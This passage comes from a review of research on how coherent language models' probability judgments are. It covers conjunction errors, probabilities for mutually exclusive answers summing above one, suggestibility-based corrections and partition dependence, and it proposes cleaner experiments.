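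The correlation may have a simpler explanation. The questions covered every combination of winners, so each "and" question had an opposite among the "or" questions. For example, the opposite of "Trump wins Ohio and Missouri" is "Biden wins Ohio or Missouri". Suppose GPT-5 gives Trump a 68% chance of winning Ohio and a 70% chance of winning both states, an "and" error of 2 points. If its probabilities for opposites always add up to 100%, it gives Biden a 32% chance of winning Ohio and a 30% chance of winning Ohio or Missouri, an "or" error of 2 points. Every "and" error then comes with an equal "or" error, so the correlation has to be close to 1 whatever causes the errors.

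The nearly identical rates of 18.8% and 18.7% fit this explanation. People's answers for opposites are far from adding up to 100%, so their two kinds of error don't have to rise and fall together. The choice of states could also have raised the correlation, because GPT-5's rates of both errors differed strongly between the test's two sets of three states. The correlation is therefore poor evidence about how GPT-5 arrives at its probabilities.

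### How much help did GPT-5 have?

GPT-5 had its seven most recent questions and answers in its context. The six questions about single results came first, so when it gave the second candidate's chance of winning a state, its answer for the first candidate was still in the context. It could get a perfect score on these pairs of opposite results by subtracting its first answer from 100.

GPT-5 probably did the same with the four possible results in two states. When four exact probabilities are each rounded to a whole number, their sum misses 100% by a point about a third of the time. GPT-5 gave whole numbers, and their sum missed by only a tenth of a point on average. Questions about the same two states came in the same block, so some of its earlier answers would have been visible to it.

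By contrast, most of GPT-5's answers about single results were no longer in its visible history when it was asked the "and" and "or" questions, where it made its errors. Andrews and Sarkar's experiment with stock returns found a similar difference between asking questions separately and asking them together. Imannezhad and colleagues expect the amount of visible history to matter little, but they didn't vary it.

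The comparison with people is still fair, because they had similar help. Participants answered the six questions about single results in one block, and the sum of their answers for the two candidates was off from 100% by 25 points on average. GPT-5 was clearly more coherent than people under roughly the same conditions. But its near-perfect score on opposites doesn't show that it would give matching answers in two separate conversations.

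The personas seem to have made little difference. The researchers found no reliable effect of age, gender or education on GPT-5's error rates, apart from a weak interaction between gender and education. The 553 runs are therefore closer to 553 repetitions of two questionnaires than to answers from 553 different respondents. They give a precise estimate for these six states but provide less evidence about other subjects.

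GPT-5 may also have known who won the 2020 election. To check whether this made it more coherent, the researchers repeated the test with 100 of the personas and the 2028 election, using an unnamed Democrat and an unnamed Republican. The error rates fell further, to 12.9% for "and" and 14.7% for "or", so knowledge of the result can't explain the low rates. GPT-5 also doesn't seem to have simply reported the 2020 result, because on average it made Trump the favorite in Georgia by 10 points, although Biden won the state.

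### New characters in place of Linda

Early tests of the conjunction fallacy in models used the Linda problem itself. Jhang (2026) notes in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* that GPT-3 committed the fallacy when Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave it the problem in a 2023 study. According to Imannezhad and colleagues, several studies found fewer such errors in GPT-4 than in GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

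Many books and web pages contain the Linda problem and its solution. A model trained on them can answer the problem correctly even if it doesn't apply the rule for "and" to other questions.

*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested Jev, the commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, on the original problem and an edited version with the same structure. In both, one option was that a person has a certain occupation, and the other was that the person has that occupation and belongs to an activist group. Jev chose correctly in all 500 runs of the original and incorrectly in all 500 runs of the edited version.

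Jev strongly favored the wrong option on the edited version. It gave the correct option an average probability of between 2% and 3%, compared with about 87% or 94% on the original, depending on which option came first. Because the test used only one edited problem, it can't show how often Jev makes this error, but it does show that a model can score perfectly on the original without following the rule.

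Models can also get a familiar problem wrong when it is altered so that the right answer changes. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) added a sentence to Linda's description saying that she is active in the feminist movement. The options became "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda is active in the feminist movement". Neither is a conjunction, and the description makes the second certain. The paper gives the response of OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, as an example of faulty reasoning.

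Jhang avoided the problem by writing new character sketches. The conjunction test was one of five experiments on known human biases, including anchoring. Each experiment also compared answers given as a single number with answers given as five weighted estimates, which Jhang then averaged. Jhang published the hypotheses and methods before collecting the main data in October and November 2026.

The tests covered GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash at low and high reasoning settings, and two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B ran without a reasoning phase.

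One of the 20 sketches describes Tomasz, who is 34, hikes nearly every weekend with a camera and a field guide, and lists every bird species he sees. Each sketch came with a statement that fits the person and a less likely one, in this case that Tomasz belongs to a local birdwatching club and that he drives a long-haul truck. The models gave probabilities for each statement, for both together and for at least one, either in four separate calls or all in one call. In the separate calls, GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 2% chance that Tomasz is both a truck driver and a club member.

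Jhang subtracted the probability of the less likely statement from the probability that both were true. The rule for "and" requires the result to be zero or negative, so a positive average is a sign of the conjunction fallacy. The table shows the averages for single-number answers, in percentage points.

| Model | Separate questions | Joint question | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −1.4 | −3.9 | 2.5 |
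| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −1.5 | −3.8 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | +0.1 | −3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | −1.1 | −4.5 | 3.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +9.6 | −7.8 | 17.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.0 | −2.8 | 15.8 |

The three commercial models showed no sign of the fallacy on average. Their averages under separate questioning were near or below zero, and those for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the high setting of Gemini were low enough that Jhang flagged them as going against the fallacy. Going against it is correct here, not a bias in the opposite direction, because Tomasz is less likely to be both a truck driver and a birdwatcher than to be a truck driver. These figures aren't comparable with GPT-5's 18.8%, because a model can make individual errors that don't show up in its average.

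The two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-120b, erred in the same direction as people when they rated each statement in a separate call. On average, Qwen3-8B rated the combination 13 points above the less likely statement alone. The error disappeared from the averages when all four statements were in one call. gpt-oss-120b made the error even though it ran at a medium reasoning setting, which suggests that reasoning before answering doesn't guarantee coherence. Jhang treats the results for these two models as descriptive and doesn't use them to test the hypotheses about conjunctions.

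Asking about the statements together also lowered the probability that the commercial models gave the combination, relative to the less likely statement, by 2.3 to 3.4 points. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are smaller than the 5 points that Jhang had set in advance as the smallest effect of practical interest. The models could be showing a weak form of the human error, rating the combination slightly too likely when asked about each statement separately. Or they might exaggerate the gap between the two statements when they see both. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing the correct gap, which depends on how many truck drivers with Tomasz's hobbies join a birdwatching club. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one number had no confirmed effect on any of these results.

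Some of the separate answers would have changed if Jhang had asked again. When some of the conjunction questions were repeated, GPT-6.1 Sol gave the same number in 26 of 48 cases and gpt-oss-120b in 11. A single case where a model rates "A and B" a point or two above A is therefore weak evidence of a fallacy. An average excess of 10 points over 20 sketches is much harder to explain by random variation.

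### When the question has no numbers

Tests that ask for percentages may miss errors that appear when a model reasons in words. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (2025) also uses numerical probabilities, but for claims in general. It checks whether the probabilities a model gives a claim and its negation add up to 1, and whether the model rates a more specific claim as no more probable than a more general one. It gives examples of models breaking both rules.

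In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 models yes-or-no questions about what follows from sentences containing words such as "probably" and "might" instead of numerical probabilities. For example, if Anna and Ben will probably both come to a party, then Anna will probably come. But if Anna will probably come and Ben will probably come, it doesn't follow that both probably will. If each has an independent 60% chance of coming, the chance that both come is 36%.

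Most of the models favored one answer, "yes" or "no", regardless of the logic. The researchers therefore measured each model's accuracy separately on questions where "yes" was correct and questions where "no" was correct, and used the lower figure as its score. A model that always answers "yes" scores zero, and random guessing scores about 50%. Only 9 of the 29 models did better than random guessing.

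The wording of a negation mattered too. Asking whether something is "incorrect" should get the same answer as asking whether it is "not correct", but accuracy differed by up to 64 percentage points between such versions. Part of this difference may be a reasonable response to ordinary English, in which "Is it not correct that...?" often invites the listener to agree.

Hasan and colleagues' results are less direct evidence than they suggest against the claim that GPT-5 has a consistent internal model of probability. They didn't test GPT-5, most of their models were open, and a bias towards "yes" can't affect an answer that has to be a percentage. Their objection that Imannezhad and colleagues used only one form of question is stronger. Imannezhad and colleagues anticipate this objection by saying that varying prompts had little effect in their other work, but they didn't try it in this study.

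## Do a model's probabilities for the parts add up to more than the whole?

When people separately judge the probabilities of three or more possibilities that exclude each other, their judgments usually add up to more than 100%. To test a model for the same error, researchers take several answers of which at most one can be right, ask the model about each in a separate call, and add up its confidences.

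The test can detect totals that are too high even when the list of answers is incomplete. If a model gives 60% to each of two birth years for one person, the total is already 120%, and other years could only add to it. The test can't detect totals that are too low unless the list covers every possibility, because the missing probability may belong to an answer that isn't on the list.

### Ten answers to a trivia question

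Wang and Stengel-Eskin ran this test on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, using 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA. For each question, they collected the model's own answer and used beam search to find nine alternatives. Beam search follows several probable continuations of a text at once, so the alternatives were answers the model might well have given. They then showed the model one answer at a time and asked whether it was correct. They measured its confidence as P(True), the probability it assigned to "True", so the results don't come from how models write percentages.

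A total could be anywhere from 0 to 10. Many exceeded 1, even on questions the model had answered correctly. Totals were higher on average when the model's answer was wrong. The same difference appeared with GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for leading models, and with claims from biographies a model had written.

If Qwen3-8B's probabilities reflected gaps in its knowledge, it would reject most of the candidates on the questions it got wrong, and the totals for those questions would be lower. If it had firm but false beliefs, it would accept one wrong answer and reject the others, so the totals would be about the same whether it was right or wrong. Some of the questions it got wrong had totals near 0, but the higher average suggests that the model often accepts several incompatible answers when it has little knowledge of the subject.

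Some answers overlap, and counting both "a jar of pickles" and "a jar of pickled gherkins" in full would inflate the total. The researchers therefore used a small language model that estimates whether one statement implies or contradicts another. Each alternative c gets two weights:

- uniqueness = 1 / Σ P(c′ implies c), where the sum runs over all the alternatives c′, including c itself
- contradiction = the average of P(c contradicts the model's answer) and P(the model's answer contradicts c)

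The total is the model's confidence in its own answer, plus its confidence in each alternative multiplied by a uniqueness weight and a contradiction weight. Two alternatives that mean the same thing get a uniqueness weight of 1/2 each, so together they count as one. An alternative compatible with the model's own answer gets a contradiction weight near 0, so it hardly counts.

One question asked what a character in the James Bond film *The Living Daylights* kept in her cello case. The table shows Qwen3-8B's confidence in each answer, with the two weights multiplied together.

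| Answer | P(True) | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gun (the model's answer) | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| A bomb | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A stash of drugs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A set of keys | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| A jar of spiders | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| A jar of pickled gherkins | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| A jar of pickles | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A jar of honey | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
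| A secret weapon | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A pair of binoculars | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Total | 7.8 | | 5.9 |

This question isn't a perfect test, because a cello case can hold both a gun and a set of keys. In an example that avoids this problem, the researchers asked GPT-4.1 how many years Mohamed Abdelaziz Djaït served as Mufti of Tunisia, and had it write a percentage for each of ten possible answers, from one year to ten. It gave 100% to eight of them and 80% to the other two, for a weighted total of 9.56. The correct answer is three years. Seeing a number in the question might be weak evidence for it, but that can't justify giving 100% to eight answers.

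### One factor for every answer

Wang and Stengel-Eskin attribute the excess to suggestibility, a model's tendency to give a claim more credence because the prompt mentions it. They propose that a model's stated confidence in a claim is its latent confidence, the confidence it would have without this effect, multiplied by a factor β:

stated confidence = β × latent confidence

They assume that β is about the same for every answer to a given question, because the model draws on the same knowledge to judge them all. They also assume that the latent confidences are coherent, so they add up to 1 if the list covers every possibility. The stated confidences then add up to β, and dividing each one by that total recovers the latent confidence. If a person must have been born in 1980 or 1990 and the model gives each year 0.6, the total is 1.2 and the latent confidence in each year is 0.5. In the cello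 example, the confidence in "a gun" falls from 1.00 to 1.00/5.9, or 0.17.

If the total is below 1, the method leaves the confidence unchanged, because the list may be missing an answer the model would accept.

The shared factor can only be an approximation. No confidence can exceed 1, so a claim and its negation can't total more than 2. The ten answers about the cello case total 5.9, so the same factor can't apply to both those answers and the pair "a gun" and "not a gun".

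Some of the excess may also be noise. In one of the biography examples, Qwen3-8B gave 0.07 to the claim that the actress Kalki Koechlin played Chandni in *Chandni Chowk to China*. It gave 1.00 to the same sentence with stray asterisks. The weighted total for that example was 1.48, but it would have been about 1.0 if both versions had received 0.07.

### What dividing by the total does to calibration

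The researchers tested the method on four datasets: TriviaQA, SimpleQA, claims from biographies of 183 people, and biomedical questions from BioASQ. They also averaged its confidence score with one from repeated sampling, which is the share of a model's sampled answers that agree with its main answer. For this combined score, they computed each measure with half the usual number of alternatives or samples.

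The table gives the calibration error, the average gap in percentage points between confidence and the share of correct answers. Lower is better.

| Dataset and model | P(True) | Divided by total | Repeated sampling | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-1.7B | 38.7 | 8.4 | 23.3 | 17.7 |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 18.9 | 16.8 | 6.5 | 4.4 |
| TriviaQA, Gemma-3-4B | 30.0 | 21.8 | 30.3 | 12.1 |
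| TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B | 24.0 | 17.1 | 23.6 | 9.7 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-32B | 15.3 | 19.4 | 12.9 | 6.5 |
| SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 | 54.7 | 16.4 | 22.0 | 8.9 |
| SimpleQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.9 | 10.5 | 17.0 | 8.8 |
| Biographies, Gemma-3-4B | 52.7 | 12.3 | 19.7 | 17.2 |
| Biographies, Qwen3-8B | 43.3 | 19.1 | 16.2 | 7.6 |
| BioASQ, Qwen3-32B | 25.5 | 10.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 |

Dividing by the total reduced the error in nine of the ten cases, and the combined score beat repeated sampling in all ten. On TriviaQA, the combined method also reduced the calibration error of written percentages by about 20 points on average across the four smaller models.

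In all ten cases, dividing each confidence by its question's total raised the chance that a right answer got more confidence than a wrong one. For GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, that chance rose from 64% to 73%. The models were overconfident, so almost anything that lowered their confidence would have improved their calibration. Dividing every confidence by 2 might have done so too, but it wouldn't have changed how the answers ranked. The totals therefore contain information about individual questions, as the suggestibility account predicts.

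This also helps explain the exception, Qwen3-32B on TriviaQA. Dividing by the total ranked its answers better but made its calibration worse, probably because it pushed confidence too low. In the cello example, for instance, the method left only 17% for an answer that was nearly right (the reference answer is "a machine gun").

The results also depend heavily on the weights for overlapping answers. Without these weights, dividing P(True) by the total gave Qwen3-8B a calibration error of 35.8 points on TriviaQA, higher than the error without the division.

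### When only one outcome can happen

Forecasting questions often come with a complete list of outcomes, so a total below 100% is also an error. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called Prophet Arena from questions on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. They concluded that most models understand that some outcomes exclude each other, such as different teams winning the same championship.

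This check was probably easier to pass than one that asked about each outcome in isolation. In the benchmark's usual setup, a model forecasts every outcome of an event from the same material, which includes recent news and the current market prices. If only one outcome can happen, those prices should add up to roughly 100%, because traders can profit when they don't. A model that stays close to the prices will look coherent even if its own separate judgments wouldn't add up to 100%.

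In *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, Kotawala (2026) studied a harder situation, in which an AI agent splits a question into parts and sends each part to a different model. Kotawala took 100 questions, most with three or four possible outcomes, and assigned the outcomes at random to four models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model saw its outcome as a yes-or-no question, without the list of alternatives, and gave eight answers, which Kotawala averaged.

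The totals ranged from 0.71 to 2.50, and about nine in ten were above 1. The highest was for a question about which kind of US AI startup would have the largest stock market launch in 2026. The models gave infrastructure companies a probability of 0.39, model developers 0.73, application companies 0.67 and others 0.71. Some of that excess may come from vague categories, since a company that builds both models and applications could fit two of them.

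Different models judged different outcomes, so these totals don't measure the bias of any one model. Even if each model were coherent, a mixture of their answers could total more or less than 1. But with random assignment, the high and low totals would tend to cancel out, leaving an average of about 1. The actual average was about 1.4, which suggests that at least some of the models would give probabilities totaling more than 1 if they judged all the outcomes separately.

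Another of Kotawala's experiments also suggests that mixing models isn't the main problem. On a set of prediction market questions, Kotawala made each model's answers coherent before mixing them. This reduced the incoherence that remained after mixing by about two thirds, from 0.31 to 0.10, measured by how far the answers have to move to become coherent. Most of the incoherence was therefore already in the individual models' answers, though this measure doesn't show whether their totals were too high or too low.

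A later run with stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, used the same adjustment. The remaining incoherence was 39% smaller than with the original four models but still appeared in 98% of cases. Because of the adjustment, this result reflects disagreement between the models and can't show whether stronger models give lower totals.

To make a set of probabilities add up to 1, Kotawala's method usually subtracts the same amount from each, while Wang and Stengel-Eskin's divides each by the total. In the startup example, subtraction would reduce the probability for infrastructure companies from 39% to about 2%, and division would reduce it to 16%. Both sets of answers are coherent, so choosing between them requires another criterion.

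### Three options in one reply

Another way to deal with totals that are too high is to ask about all the outcomes together. In a preregistered test with 768 judgments, Jhang compared asking about options separately and together, using sets of three that covered every possibility. In one version, the model gave all three probabilities in a single reply, without having to make them add up to 100%, and Jhang then divided each by their total. This reduced error to a limited extent, but there was no confirmed gain in accuracy. The result concerns the size of the errors, so it doesn't establish whether the separate answers added up to more than 100%.

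Other comparisons of separate and joint questioning disagree. According to Wang and Stengel-Eskin, Nafar and colleagues (2025) got better estimates by asking separately and then dividing each answer by the total. Kotawala found that joint questioning was clearly better on logically related forecasting questions, with an average Brier score of 0.15 compared with 0.22 for separate questioning. These studies used different tasks and models, which may explain the disagreement.

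Asking for all the probabilities together also hides the information in the totals, because a model that sees all its answers can make their probabilities add up. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin had the four smaller models list ten guesses with probabilities in one reply, the average calibration error on TriviaQA was 32 points, compared with 28 points when the models judged only their own answer.

### Is this the human error?

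Kotawala's totals look like the human pattern, in which there is no excess with two parts and a growing excess with more. The totals average about 1.0 for questions with two outcomes, 1.3 for those with three and 1.7 for those with four. However, only a handful of questions had two outcomes, and these were about sports, such as which conference would produce the basketball champion. A model with little information about such a question can answer 50% for each side and be coherent by luck. The questions with three and four outcomes also covered different subjects, so the number of outcomes may not explain the difference.

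A simple pull towards 50% would produce almost the same averages. If every answer moves a fraction w of the way from a coherent probability to 50%, the total for n outcomes is:

total = 1 + w × (n/2 − 1)

With w = 0.6, this gives totals of 1.0 for two outcomes, 1.3 for three and 1.6 for four. This explanation doesn't require the models to overlook any alternatives, whereas support theory suggests that people do overlook some.

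But a pull towards 50% can't explain the most extreme trivia results, because it can't raise the total for ten answers above 5, which is ten times 50%. The totals of 5.9 and 9.56 require a model that leans towards "yes" when shown a plausible answer. Such a model should also give an event and its negation more than 100% in total, which people on average don't.

Yang and colleagues found some evidence that models lean towards "yes" when forecasting. They asked five models for the probability that an event would happen and, separately, that it wouldn't. Averaging the first number with 100% minus the second improved calibration for four of the five models, which the researchers take as a sign that models are overconfident in "yes" outcomes. The evidence is weak because averaging two noisy answers can improve calibration even if neither is biased.

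If support theory applied to models, naming the alternatives to an event should lower the probability a model gives it, just as naming the event's parts should raise it. Kotawala's experiments come close to testing this. When each model was shown the other possible outcomes along with its own, the average incoherence on 100 questions fell from 0.24 to 0.09. Since most totals had been too high, the models presumably lowered their answers. But a model can also infer from a list of outcomes that the probabilities must add up to 100%, so the drop in incoherence may have nothing to do with the alternatives being more salient.

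No published study appears to have tested models for both parts of the human pattern, using one model and separate calls throughout. A suitable experiment could adapt the one with college majors. The researchers would write new descriptions of students, each majoring in exactly one of four subjects, so that the model couldn't rely on remembering the original study. They would then ask, in separate calls and several times each, about:

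- each of the four majors
- "not economics"
- "political science, psychology or sociology"

The next table shows what three explanations predict if the evidence favors all four majors equally. The figures for support theory are based on the invented numbers in the earlier example.

| Explanation | Total for the four majors | "Economics" plus "not economics" | Naming the other three majors instead of saying "not economics" |
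|---|---|---|---|
| Support theory | 133% | 100% | Raises the answer from 67% to 71% |
| Each answer moves a fifth of the way to 50% | 120% | 100% | Leaves the answer at 70% |
| Suggestibility raises each answer by a fifth | 120% | 120% | Leaves the answer at 90% |

All three explanations predict a total above 100% for the four majors, so the total alone can't identify the cause. The other two measurements can distinguish between them. Repeating the experiment with the same students but grouping the subjects into two, three or six categories would show whether the excess grows with the number of parts when the topic stays the same.

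Even if a model's answers matched support theory on every measurement, another explanation would be possible. The model might start from equal probabilities for the possibilities in the question. It would then start from 1/2 for "not economics" but from 3/4 if the question named the other three of the four majors, so its answer would rise as support theory predicts.

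## Does the answer change with how the possibilities are divided?

If a model starts by dividing probability equally among the possibilities in a question, the probability it gives an event should fall when the question lists more alternatives to it. People's answers show this pattern, as in the questions about the hottest day of the week. No published study appears to have tested this cleanly on a language model that states its probabilities, although several have run similar tests.

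Partition dependence is different from breaking the law of total probability, which requires a model's direct estimate to equal the one you can calculate from its answers about separate cases. A model that gives Sunday 29% under one wording and 18% under the other is partition dependent, and there are no cases to combine. If a model gives a home win 50% when its own answers about rain and dry weather imply 42%, it has broken the law of total probability, even though nobody changed the list of possible results.

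### Adding options to a list

Most of the evidence on option lists comes from decision models such as Jev, which choose from a list and return a probability for each option. Researchers test whether these models follow the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the rule that adding an option should not change the odds between two options already on the list. If the right answer has 60% and the next most likely option has 20%, and a new option gets 10%, the first two should drop to 54% and 18%, which keeps the odds at 3 to 1.

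In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026), Jev broke the rule that adding an option should not change the relative odds of the existing ones. Each added option shifted the odds between the right answer and its rival by more than noise could explain, and the shift grew with the logarithm of the number of options. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) repeated the test on an open model, keeping the right answer and one rival fixed while adding the other options one at a time. It also used the model's answers about pairs of options to predict its answers to full lists. These predictions were a good guide to which option the model would choose, but they missed the probability of the right answer by 9 to 23 percentage points on average. A probability from such a model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which options were listed.

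A model that starts by giving every option an equal share would also shift the odds when options are added. Suppose the evidence favors the right answer over the wrong one by 90% to 10%, and the model puts a weight of 0.2 on equal shares. With only those two options, it gives them 82% and 18%, or odds of 4.6 to 1. If five nearly impossible options are added, it gives the original two about 75% and 11%, or 6.9 to 1. But equal shares depend only on the number of options, while Jev's shifts also depended on which existing option the new one resembled.

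Suppose options A and B each have 50%, and someone adds an exact copy of B. If the three options share the probability equally, each gets a third, and A loses 17 points although nothing about it has changed. Tversky's 1972 theory of human choice, elimination by aspects, predicts that the copy takes its share only from B, because it resembles B, so A keeps 50% and the two copies get 25% each. The Jev study describes its results as partial substitution, which lies between these two predictions.

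*Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026) calls the loss to A "option splitting" and connects it to the last step of the calculation in many models. The model gives every option a score, and a function called softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total. A copy of B has the same score as B, so it gets its own full share. The result looks just like partition dependence in people, but it doesn't require a starting assumption of equal shares. This explanation applies to probabilities calculated from option scores. When a model writes "30%", it generates the number as text and may not have divided probability among the options this way.

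Removing an option can change a model's probabilities in ways that equal shares can't explain. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives an example from tests with the World Values Survey question about how important family is in your life. A model might give 84% to "very important" and 7% to "not very important" when "not at all important" is on the list, but 75% and 15% when it isn't. If the model were mixing an equal share for each option with fixed evidence, both numbers would rise, because each remaining option would get a larger share.

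The rule holds better in some tests. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) gave decision models lists with several correct choices, then removed the choice with the highest probability. Scaling up the remaining probabilities predicted the average probability of the next correct choice to within 1 to 13 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset.

### One place, two labels

In general-purpose language models, the closest match to the human effect involves population estimates rather than probabilities. The US Census Bureau divides counties into tracts, and tracts into smaller areas called block groups. In *Same Place, Different Answer*, Shah, Joshi and Joshi (2026) asked three models to estimate the populations of 300 tracts and their 964 block groups in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, using a separate call for each area.

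Sixty of the tracts contain only one block group, so the tract and the block group cover the same land and residents. The prompts gave the same center point and land area for both. But when the prompt called the area a block group, the median estimate was 17% lower for GPT-6.1 Sol, 27% lower for GPT-6 Luna and 29% lower for GPT-5.4 than when it called it a tract. GPT-6.1 Sol's median block-group estimate was 1,228 people, almost the same as the county's median block group (1,218) and well below the actual median for these areas (1,526).

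The models seem to start from a typical size for the type of area and adjust too little for the particular place. This also explains why their estimates for block groups don't add up to their estimates for tracts. If a model answered 1,200 for every block group and 3,600 for every tract, the block-group estimates would add up to a third less than the tract estimate in a tract with two block groups, the same in a tract with three, and two thirds more in a tract with five. The models' actual answers show a weaker version of this pattern. The table shows the median difference between the sum of the block-group estimates and the tract estimate.

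| Block groups in the tract | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same area) | −17% | −27% | −29% |
| 2 | −2% | −12% | −7% |
| 3 | +9% | +1% | +10% |
| 4 | +21% | +11% | +8% |
| 5 | +29% | +16% | +30% |
| 6 or 7 | +37% | +24% | +44% |

The excess grows with the number of parts, as subadditivity does in people. It is too large to be random variation between runs. The median mismatch, ignoring direction, was 16% to 27%, while random variation alone would almost never produce more than 6% to 11%.

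Starting from a typical size is more reasonable than starting from equal shares, because typical sizes are facts about the county. Simple statistical formulas that estimate one area at a time from similar information show the same pattern. Even the different answers for the same place are partly defensible, because "block group" usually means one of several parts of a tract, and the prompt didn't say that this tract had only one. The two questions about Sunday, by contrast, give people exactly the same information.

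Missing information can't fully explain the mismatch, though. In a smaller study of 30 tracts, Shah and colleagues told the models how many block groups each tract had. The median mismatch fell from 12.0% to 9.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 17.2% to 12.0% for GPT-6 Luna, but it rose from 15.3% to 19.8% for GPT-5.4.

### A cleaner test

To test for partition dependence, researchers have to change only the list of alternatives, but many comparisons of question formats also change the event. In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) asked six older models 4,326 short factual questions, first without options and then with the right answer listed among three wrong ones. With the options, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 35% to 73%, and its calibration error fell from 45 percentage points to 4. But each confidence score refers to the answer the model gave, and many answers changed when the options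 were added. Judging by the accuracy and calibration error, GPT-4o's average confidence was roughly 80% without the options and between 70% and 77% with them, so it may hardly have changed.

Forecasting studies haven't answered this question. Andrews and Sarkar listed the same four ranges for a stock's return in every prompt, so their results don't show whether a different number of ranges would change the answers. The prompt for *AlphaBet* (2026), a forecasting agent, tells the model to let the evidence move its answers away from "a reflexive uniform split". This suggests that its developers expected the model to lean towards equal probabilities, but it isn't a measurement of that tendency.

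Making the probabilities add up to 100% wouldn't stop them from changing with how the outcomes are divided. According to FutureSearch's *Forecast Categorical and Threshold Questions*, separate yes-or-no forecasts for each outcome don't add up to 100%, so the company's system researches all the outcomes together. But a system could still give a candidate 29% when the options are "this candidate" and "anyone else", and 19% when all six candidates are named, even if the probabilities in each list add up to 100%.

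A cleaner test could use an invented delivery company with six depots, four in the north and two in the south. Every prompt would name all six and give the same records of past deliveries. The model would then give the probability that Harlow, one of the southern depots, will handle the most deliveries next month. Only the list of answers would change:

- Harlow, or any other depot
- Harlow, Marsden, or any other depot
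- each of the six depots by name

A second question would be how likely the busiest depot is to be in the north, with the list showing either two regions or six depots, four of them northern. As with the weekday question, a model that starts by giving each listed option an equal share should give a higher answer when the depots are listed, because it would start from 4/6 instead of 1/2.

Suppose the evidence alone gives Harlow 20% and each of the others 16%. The table shows what different explanations predict. The pulls towards equal shares and towards 50% each have a weight of 0.3. Under support theory, depots grouped under a single label lose a third of their support. Suggestibility raises each answer by a fifth.

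| Explanation | Harlow, 2 options | Harlow, 3 options | Harlow, 6 options | North, 2 options | North, 6 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 20% | 20% | 20% | 64% | 64% |
| Pull towards equal shares | 29% | 24% | 19% | 60% | 65% |
| Pull towards 50% | 29% | 29% | 29% | 60% | 60% |
| Support theory | 27% | 25% | 20% | 64% | 64% |
| Suggestibility | 24% | 24% | 24% | 77% | 77% |

Equal shares and support theory make similar predictions about Harlow, but only equal shares predict a change in the answer about the north. This is true only if the northern and southern depots lose the same fraction of their support when the list groups them by region. If the larger group lost more, support theory would also predict a rise.

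The test would also measure the effect of an "other" category. People tend to give too little probability to possibilities grouped under "all other causes". *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* relates this error, called pruning bias, to partition dependence. In this example, a pull towards equal shares gives "any other depot" 71% on the shortest list, but the same five depots total 81% when listed separately.

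The effects in people were often only a few points, so the test would need many repetitions. If a model's answers to the same prompt vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, running each wording five times for each of 40 invented companies would measure the average difference between two lists to within about 2 points.

### Putting an estimate together from cases

There is much better evidence on the law of total probability. Potash tested seven models, giving them small sets of records from which they had to infer a hidden fact. The items came in four types:

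- **Sources:** one to three sources have reported on a claim, and their track records help to show whether a particular source is careful or careless.
- **Faults:** an inspection log gives clues about which of three faults a machine has.
- **Batteries:** a table of counts shows how batteries from two production lines performed with slow and fast charging.
- **Linked claims:** a claim is true only if all its parts are true, and sources of varying reliability have reported on the parts.

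Some items state all the probabilities, so the model can calculate the answer. Others describe them with words such as "usually", and the model has to choose its own numbers. Potash could compute the correct answer to every item, so accuracy and coherence can be measured separately.

The test uses one call to get the probability of the event, then two calls for each possible state of the hidden fact, one to get the probability of that state and one to get the probability of the event in that state. With K states, that makes 1 + 2K separate calls. If the hidden fact is whether a source is careful or careless, there are two states, so the test takes five calls.

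In one item, the question is whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. Three sources have reported on it, including a newspaper that says the plant will stay open. The records imply a 0.258 probability that the newspaper is careful. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless. The overall probability is therefore:

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

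Potash measures the gap in log-odds between a model's direct answer and the answer calculated from the cases. The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). If a model gets all four pieces right but answers 0.35 when asked directly, the log-odds are −0.62 for the direct answer and −0.81 for the calculated one, a gap of about 0.2. On this scale, a move from 1% to 2% is about the same size as a move from 33% to 50%. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

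For the items asked in three wordings, Potash separated noise from lasting inconsistency in three steps:

1. Calculate how much the gap for each item varies between the three wordings. The average of these variances is the noise.
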